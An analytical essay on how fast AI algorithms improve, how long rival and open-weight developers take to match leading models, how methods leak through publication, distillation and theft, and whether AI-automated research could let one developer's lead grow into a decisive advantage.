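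Most of the progress in computer algorithms, as in language models, comes from a few cases. Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms, where a family is the known ways of solving one problem, such as sorting a list. About half had improved little or not at all since their invention, while 14 percent had improved so much that the paper called the change transformative.

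Language-model training differs from these problems because a training method consists of dozens of choices about data, network and schedule that developers test by experiment. This gives them more places to find small gains and more ways to keep those gains private. A better sorting method, by contrast, has a mathematical proof, and anyone who reads the paper can use it at once.

### Sudden discoveries and sudden effects

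How suddenly a discovery is made doesn't determine how suddenly it takes effect. The Transformer was close to a sudden discovery. Google researchers described it in a single paper in 2017, but developers needed years to build training runs large enough to get its full benefit. Because Google published it, competitors had it from the start.

Still, the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2017 compute levels is far above the gain needed to outweigh rivals, which was a little over fourfold for one of five equal developers and a little over ninefold for China. So a gain large enough to upset a balance has occurred at least once in the past decade. We don't know how long Google could have kept it secret, or how soon someone else would have found something similar.

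OpenAI's progress in 2026 looks like the opposite case, where gradual research had a sudden effect. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

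gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, uses public information to offer a more ordinary explanation for that chart than the secret breakthrough a rival might suspect. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, nicknamed Spud, as two years of research arriving at the same time. On this account, the company fixed its training problems, applied everything it had learned, and used chips it had not been able to put into one run before. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks other explanations should have to beat this one.

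If gw is right, the episode is less worrying than the chart suggests, because part of the fall in loss came from larger training runs, which rivals can partly foresee from a company's chip purchases. The new methods would also have accumulated over two years, giving them time to leak or occur to someone else. The capability gain was also smaller than the fall in loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that METR saw no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

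Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, are probably the clearest recent jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the resulting models cost more to run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time these models were emerging.

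Individual companies' rates of progress have changed more sharply than the field's. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the index by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Its rate of progress roughly doubled, and it overtook the others and led for a while. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, though the more popular explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents were speeding up its research. If nostalgebraist is right, the balance of power survived an efficiency jump at OpenAI that a major rival took more than a year to match in full.

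Outsiders can recognize such a jump only after a delay. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that, with realistic noise in the benchmark scores, their statistical method took two to three months to detect it. The method also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. It needs scores for new models, so it would not detect a jump in a model that a company kept to itself.

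### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies treat information about their methods as valuable to competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing the company's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Those figures show only how good the models are, not how OpenAI made them. Anthropic let METR study its research, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

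Finished models can stay private too. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The August model's loss was 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, which came out later. The November model's loss was 0.225, and it scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

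That difference of 6.9 points roughly measures how much progress a competitor would miss by looking only at public models. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so at that pace 6.9 points is about two months' work. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than its best public one, and a hidden lead of two months matters much less if the rival has a hidden model too.

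### The search for a "secret sauce"

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure how much private methods are worth. Their 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. To each model's score *y* on a multiple-choice exam, adjusted for random guessing, they fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + 0.79 log₁₀(*c*) + *T* + *D* + *e*

where *a* is a constant and *c* is the compute used in training. *T* is a bonus for the period in which the model came out and captures methods that spread through the whole field. *D* is a bonus for the developer and captures its "secret sauce", which may be better algorithms, better data or better engineering. Everything left over goes into *e*.

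The equation lets us compare methods with compute. Dividing a bonus by 0.79 and raising ten to the power of the result gives the multiple of compute that would have had the same effect. Microsoft's bonus of 1.41, for example, is equivalent to about 60 times the compute.

Developers' bonuses explain 14 to 18 percent of the differences in score. Compute explains 32 percent across the whole set of models, and the equation leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. The field's shared progress over all three periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The shared bonus was 0.70 for models from late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for later ones, so all of the gain came between the first period and the second. Three periods are only weak evidence, but they fit the idea that progress comes in bursts.

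The largest difference between developers, 61-fold, is between the most efficient large companies, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a group of small developers. The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. Converting their bonuses in the same way gives about 13-fold for xAI, ten-fold for OpenAI and nine-fold for Anthropic, relative to the small developers, so the highest and lowest of the three differ by only about 1.5-fold. Each company's figure is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction because the data include few models from these companies.

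Some of the 61-fold figure may also reflect compute that *c* leaves out. Mertens and colleagues count a "teacher" model, whose output helps to train a smaller one, as part of a developer's secret sauce, and their measure of *c* covers only the smaller model's training. A company that uses a lot of compute on a teacher and little on the smaller model will look very efficient, but a rival without the teacher could not get the same result with the same measured compute.

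The equation can't detect an efficiency jump directly, because each developer gets one bonus for the whole period. If a company discovered a powerful method halfway through, its early models would lower its average, and much of the improvement would go into *e*. That leftover term is large. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues list experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning as likely reasons. The term could also include private breakthroughs that lasted a few months, but the data can't distinguish them from noise.

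Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to keep a dominant position without better access to chips. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent after the adjustment for guessing, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. The whole improvement was 2.5 points on the log-odds scale. The extra compute added 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies' secret sauce only 0.3. The leftover term *e* subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 compared less well with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did with Meta's.

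If that is still true, a balance should be fairly safe from a private discovery, because a developer would also need far more chips, and the public could see those coming.

### Kaplan's evidence that algorithms now dominate

Kaplan gives nearly the opposite account. In his December 2026 article, he writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. According to 机器之心, he and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above that level.

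If Mertens and colleagues are right, a developer with poor access to chips can't threaten the leaders, however clever it is. If Kaplan is right, the most important differences between developers may be in their methods, where rivals can't see them. Four differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and Mertens and colleagues took the figures for many large closed models from an outside estimator. Estimates of this kind have been too high. In backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov responds to a disclosure from Anthropic by cutting his estimate of the computing power behind the Claude Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000. He had put their training at around 3 × 10^26 operations. The disclosure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so uncounted reinforcement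 learning can't explain the old figures. Nesov adds that Anthropic said "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

Errors of this size would not overturn Mertens and colleagues' result, though. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, the compute term would fall from 2.9 points to about 2.1, still most of the 2.5-point improvement. The estimate would have to be more than a hundred times too high for compute to account for less than half. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, and compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier. But if a company's compute is overestimated, its private advantage is underestimated. A company that used a third of the compute listed in the data is three times as efficient as the equation estimates, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's secret sauce could be worth considerably more than the figures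 above.

The choice of benchmark seems to matter least. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their work with hard mathematics problems, secret sauce counted for somewhat more, and the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Compute still accounted for about three quarters of performance at the frontier.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data don't include the compute a model uses while it reasons. Kaplan's evidence shows that this omission could hide large gains in capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equal at predicting text, with pretraining losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137.

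Mertens and colleagues' end point for frontier progress is a model that relied on a huge pretraining run, although o1, which came out earlier, scored higher on the index without one. When they put the reasoning models back in, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Their measure leaves out the compute these models use in reasoning, so even with this check, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

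The study ends in March 2025, about when Claude's pretraining loss began to fall again after a long pause, so it could not have included the progress Kaplan describes. The loss was 0.279 for three successive Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. Among the 2026 models, it fell from 0.250 in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, GPT-4.5 is estimated to have used about 4 × 10^27 operations. In 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier well past GPT-4.5 with some models that used under 10^26, less than a fortieth as much. The estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high, for the reason Kaplan gives, but even if it were ten times too high, Anthropic would have built much better models with less than a quarter of the compute.

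The dates and the missing reasoning models probably explain most of the conflict. Compute mattered most when companies were mainly making pretraining runs larger, and methods have mattered more since. Overestimates of compute exaggerate the disagreement, and the choice of benchmark adds little to it.

The two positions also concern different uses of compute. Mertens and colleagues count the operations in a model's training run. Kaplan says training runs have become a poor guide to capability but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So the developers with the most chips may still find most of the large efficiency gains, even if their final training runs are small. They would then be more likely to extend their lead, and a surprise from a developer with few chips would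 be less likely.

Kaplan's figures don't show how much of Anthropic's progress was private, since a company can improve quickly by using methods its competitors also have. The best available evidence is how closely the leading developers match. On the same capability index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the real gap may be smaller. Three points is less than a month of progress at the pace of Anthropic's internal models. Both companies keep their methods secret but have reached nearly the same capability, so either they found similar methods independently or their secrets spread quickly.

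## How fast do rivals catch up?

The diffusion lag is the time rivals need to match a new technique or capability. If it is short, a developer may lose the advantage from an efficiency jump before it can do much with it. Outsiders cannot measure how quickly a secret method spreads, so researchers measure how long a rival's public model takes to perform as well as the leader's.

The leading closed developers catch up with each other quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee of how long each model held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held it for about a year and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, for just over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. That median understates how long a company leads, because companies sometimes replaced their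 own models. In Epoch AI's list of record-holders, o1 follows o1-mini, which is also OpenAI's.

### Open models against closed ones

Developers with fewer chips take longer to catch up, and most of the evidence on them compares open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. For each day, it identified the best open model available and the last date when no closed model was better.

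Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, came out on 18 November 2025, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model wins in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This standard is generous to open models, and the average lag is six months if the open model has to have the higher score.

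The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. The best open model scored 8 points lower on average, and the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Earlier estimates vary widely. In 2024 TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that open models were about a year behind, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match GPT-4. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. That period includes the 16 months Llama took, so the newer method probably counts a model as caught up more easily, and the estimates of twelve, three and four months don't show a trend.

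The choice of test affects the measured lag as much as the method does. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 observations. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The lag is 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, probably because open developers train towards the public tests or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Some of the difference may arise because testers with private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work slightly worse. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since.

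### Chinese developers against American ones

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so estimates of the Chinese lag overlap with those above. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model matched GPT-4. Chinese developers took about nine months to pass OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored above it in late January 2026.

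There are three estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind American models. DeepSeek's published benchmark results put it level with American models about two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper gives a lag of 3 to 6 months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found a lag of about eight months.

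CAISI estimated a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model, and weighted five subjects equally. DeepSeek's V4 did very well in competition mathematics, scoring 97 percent on one exam where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. It did much worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On a private test of translating software into another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is not a neutral party in a contest between the United States and China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the pattern matches the difference between public and private benchmarks.

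Some figures from the summer of 2026 pointed to a smaller gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models' scores trailed American ones by 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an American model only 3.4 months older. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was nine points above GLM-5.2 on that index, and no open model had yet matched it, so the 3.4-month figure did not include its lead.

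Tests of hacking ability show how quickly open models catch up after the leaders make a sudden advance. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open models 4 to 7 months behind the leaders, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched a model from November 2025.

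In April, however, two American models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and the institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out in July. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 tasks, whereas the American models did so in 20 on average. By October, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind on a hacking index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

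| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models* | The same, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | The same, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
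| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

### From o1 to R1

The best-known case of catching up began with Q*, a project OpenAI had by November 2023 that led to o1. The technique was reinforcement learning on the model's written-out reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about it.

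OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its o1 reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It announced that it had used reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that results improved with more of this training and more time to think. Rivals now knew that the technique worked and roughly how, but OpenAI withheld the details and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Even so, several developers had reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI notes that some of them used several times less compute.

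DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI released o1-preview, whose general idea it copied. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, and its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO, in which the model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that do better than the group's average. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an experimental version that developed long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. So DeepSeek rediscovered the details of the training, and OpenAI gained little by hiding o1's reasoning. DeepSeek may have had other help, as OpenAI alleged soon afterwards that it had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

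DeepSeek's R1 matched what OpenAI had shown in September 2024, but OpenAI had released a stronger model, the full o1, that December. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores about 139, o1-mini 137 and the full o1 143. DeepSeek's revised R1 came within about a point of the full o1 in late May 2025, but by then OpenAI had released o3, which scores 147.

Observers were surprised that DeepSeek had caught up, and at such a low cost. Buck and Anders recall that even employees of American AI companies had not expected DeepSeek-V3 to be so good. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its success took $1 trillion off the value of American technology stocks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, and its speculative figure for o1 is ten times as high. It considers many of the claims about R1's low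 cost overstated.

### How an advantage leaks

Publication is the quickest way for a method to spread and the easiest to stop, because a company can choose not to publish. Anyone who reads a paper knows the method that day but needs time to make it work. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though they had limited information about it. The leading companies publish little about their newest methods, while followers with open models publish more, so publication probably helps the leaders too at present.

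Secrecy can't prevent independent discovery. Buck and Anders report that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the better rule for balancing network size against the amount of training text before DeepMind published it in 2022, so those rivals lost nothing while it was unpublished. How long a rival takes is unpredictable, but a company can slow rivals down by hiding its result as well as its method. Epoch AI compares the effect of a breakthrough to that of the first four-minute mile, because rivals put much more effort into something once they know it is possible.

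Employees carry methods with them when they change jobs, and they gossip. Buck and Anders estimate that, for an outsider who already hears the rumours, the inside information at a frontier company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a guess, though similar to the median view of the company staff they asked. It covers information that helps with AI safety, so commercially valuable methods may stay hidden for longer. Companies can also limit what any one employee can take to a competitor by keeping staff from knowing about each other's projects. Staff moves don't clearly favour the companies that are behind. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but richer companies can pay more. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

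Rivals can study a model as soon as it is released. They can learn what it can do from its answers and roughly estimate its size from its speed. Releasing a model's weights reveals its whole design, though the developer may still keep the training data secret. The developer of a closed model can reveal less by selling a finished product, such as a research assistant, that hides what the model does at each step. It can prevent rivals from learning anything this way only by not releasing the model.

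Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also depends on access to that model. It is probably the most useful way for a developer with few chips to catch up, and it doesn't take much data. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments). MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its Claude models, may have collected 100 billion tokens.

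How well distillation works depends on the size of the model being trained. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by several times, but less than tenfold. The reduction can be larger if a developer wants only a narrow skill. But a distilled model may do well on the tests it trained for and worse elsewhere, and a developer that wants strong reasoning probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

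Sellers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American rules on computing, are delaying releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. This suggests that distillation had been helping Chinese developers a good deal.

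Theft can be faster than any of these. A rival that copies a model's weights has its capabilities as soon as it can run the model, but it doesn't learn how to build the next one. If it steals the training code, it has the method but still needs chips and a training run. Publishing nothing doesn't prevent theft, because the thief may be an employee. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year.

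### What slows a follower down

Even a follower that knew a new method on the day of its release would be months behind, because it would still have to train a model with it. It usually also has to find out which details matter. Engineers learn much of this by doing the work and rarely write it down. Epoch AI cites company accounts as evidence that this is expensive. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy.

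Experiments need chips, and Chinese developers are short of them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest one in the United States.

Chinese companies have made up some of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips that the United States won't let them import. The chips can sit in a data centre in another country, and the companies use them over the internet. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes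 the rule and the blocks on distillation as a joint attack on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on.

Moonshot's expectations give some idea of the effect. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that it expects 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Suppose a company's new model is always *L* months behind on the day it comes out, and there are *I* months between releases. While the company works on its next model the leaders move on, so the lag grows from *L* to *L* + *I* before the next release, and the average is

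*L* + *I* / 2

If *L* is 4 months, doubling the interval from 6 to 12 months raises the average lag from 7 to 10 months. A company with less compute would probably also be further behind on release day, which would increase its average lag further.

The lag for China as a whole should grow less than Moonshot's, because Chinese developers take turns releasing strong models. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba each released at least two between late January and late April 2026. But taking turns will help less if the rule deprives all of them of rented chips at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could reach nine months. That isn't far above the seven-month average since 2023, so on this forecast the controls would lengthen the lag, but China would still be able to compete.

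### Matching a result without learning the method

Followers often use distillation to match the capabilities of a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. Buck and Anders point out that distillation makes open developers' algorithms look better than they are, so an open developer four months behind in capability may be further behind in algorithms.

Suppose a leader finds a way to get five times as much from its chips and sells the resulting model. A follower distils it and is nearly level a few months later. By then the leader has trained a better model, and the follower distils that one too. The lag seems stable, but the follower is still using its old methods. If the leader then stops selling its newest models, the follower has nothing to distil, and the lag begins to reflect the full difference in their methods.

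Conversely, a developer may understand a technique perfectly but lack the chips to use it at scale. It could catch up quickly if it got more compute, whereas a follower that depends on distillation would still have to find the method. Distilled models may be enough to preserve deterrence for a while, but over several generations the rivals also need the method.

### Why release dates mislead about a private jump

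The measured lags all start from the leader's release date, but the leader may have had the technique for much longer. DeepSeek matched o1-preview 4.3 months after its release, but OpenAI's lead was 14 months if counted from November 2023, when Q* already existed. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so Llama 3.1's lag grows from 16 months to about 23 if counted from the end of pretraining.

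Long delays between finishing a model and releasing it have become less common. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. But in November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was still roughly two months of progress ahead of its best public one. An open model four months behind the public frontier was therefore about six months behind Anthropic's best internal model.

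The measurements also leave out leads that nobody has closed yet, because *How far behind are open models* counts a gap only when an open model crosses the threshold. This is reasonable for measuring how long past leads lasted, and the post is explicit about it. But the average would omit the lead from a new and unusually large jump until that lead ended, even though it would matter most before then.

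The measured lags of four to eight months are probably too short for a jump that a developer keeps secret. DeepSeek caught up with o1 after OpenAI had announced that the technique worked and put a model on sale. If OpenAI had kept the model to itself, rivals could not have studied or distilled it and might not have known there was anything to look for. They would have had to rely on their own discoveries, gossip, departing employees, or theft.

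A company that hides an efficiency jump gives up the revenue from its best model while competitors sell theirs. This lost revenue is the main reason to expect a quick release, but the loss is largest when rivals are close. Buck and Anders expect a company confident of a solid lead to feel less pressure to release its models, and a large efficiency jump would give a company that confidence.

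## Does a lead grow or shrink when AI speeds up AI research?

When people did most of the research, rivals took roughly four to eight months to match the leaders' models. AI now does a growing share of that research. If this speeds up every developer, a four-month lead represents more progress than it used to, but the follower also progresses faster.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could let one project dominate the world. He was responding to people who expected gradual progress spread over many projects, none of which could innovate faster than all the others combined. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's version of their premise, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he argued, a great power with a 30-year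 lead could have conquered all the others. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and each generation of fighter planes could have shot down the previous generation until its ammunition ran out. At 10 to 100 times the speed, an equivalent lead would take only 0.3 to 3 years to build.

Kokotajlo also models how a project could get so far ahead. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate, either publishes or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas and three projects have hoarded 30, 20 and 20 more. The first project can use the most ideas, 1,030, although the other two have hoarded 40 between them. So the leader doesn't have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because its rivals don't pool their secrets.

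Kokotajlo thought such a hoard could stay secret because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up 10 to 100 times. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Allowing for all this, he put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

### Kokotajlo's retraction

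Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. He still believed that a short lead could be enough and that such leads were common.

In Kokotajlo's revised model, a project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it has. Suppose two projects share nothing, each doubles its ideas every year, and one is a year ahead. The leader has 200 ideas and the follower 100. Three years later the leader has 1,600 and the follower 800. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compared the projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first.

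If most ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks. Suppose a leader is 100 ideas ahead of a follower that gains 100 a year, so the lead is one year. Research then speeds up tenfold, and both projects get 900 public ideas a year, while the leader finds another 100 that it keeps to itself. After a year the lead has doubled to 200 ideas, but the follower, now gaining 900 a year, can cover that in less than three months. To keep a one-year lead, the leader would have needed to be 900 ideas ahead.

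The second half of that example favours the leader. If every idea makes chips 0.5 percent more productive, a lead of 100 ideas means a capability ratio of about 1.6, and a lead of 200 means about 2.7. So the lead measured in months can shrink while the capability ratio grows. When a commenter suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was makeshift.

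### What four months are worth

The capability ratio between two developers on the same path, with equal amounts of compute, is

*R* = *g*^(*sL*)

where *g* is the normal yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, *s* is how many times faster than normal research is going, and *L* is the clock-time lead in years. With the two rates of growth that studies of past progress support best, threefold and sixfold a year, a four-month lead gives these ratios:

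| Pace of research | Ratio at threefold a year | Ratio at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Twice as fast | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Ten times as fast | 39 | 390 |

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a follower four months behind could make up for the gap by buying 80 percent more chips than the leader. At ten times that pace, it would need 390 times as many chips as the leader, which nobody could buy. To still need only 80 percent more, it would have to cut its lag from four months to 12 days. Rediscovering a method with the help of AI might become that much faster, but hiring a rival's employee or waiting for a new data centre probably wouldn't.

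Because capability rises only with the logarithm of compute, a ratio of 390 corresponds to about one point on Ho and colleagues' scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while a ratio of 1.8 corresponds to a tenth of a point. Growth from 1.8 to 390 would therefore put two nearly equal products about a generation apart. The leader could also run far more copies if the gain applied to running models as well as training them.

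### The software feedback loop

A speed-up of two or ten times might lead to further speed-ups, because better AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. This is the software feedback loop. Eth and Davidson studied it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that AI can do all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed.

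Their simplest model begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows because ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

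But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. The next doubling takes just over a month, and each one after that is shorter. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, so the model must stop applying before then.

These cases differ in how much research each doubling of efficiency requires. Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times the level of the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and at *r* = 3 it takes 37 percent less time.

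The value of *r* also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose a follower starts on the accelerating path four months after the leader. At month seven, the leader has doubled its efficiency seven times and the follower once, so the capability ratio is 64. On the slowing path, the leader has doubled twice by month seven and the follower once, so the ratio is 2. As each doubling takes longer, four months becomes a smaller fraction of one doubling and the ratio falls towards 1.

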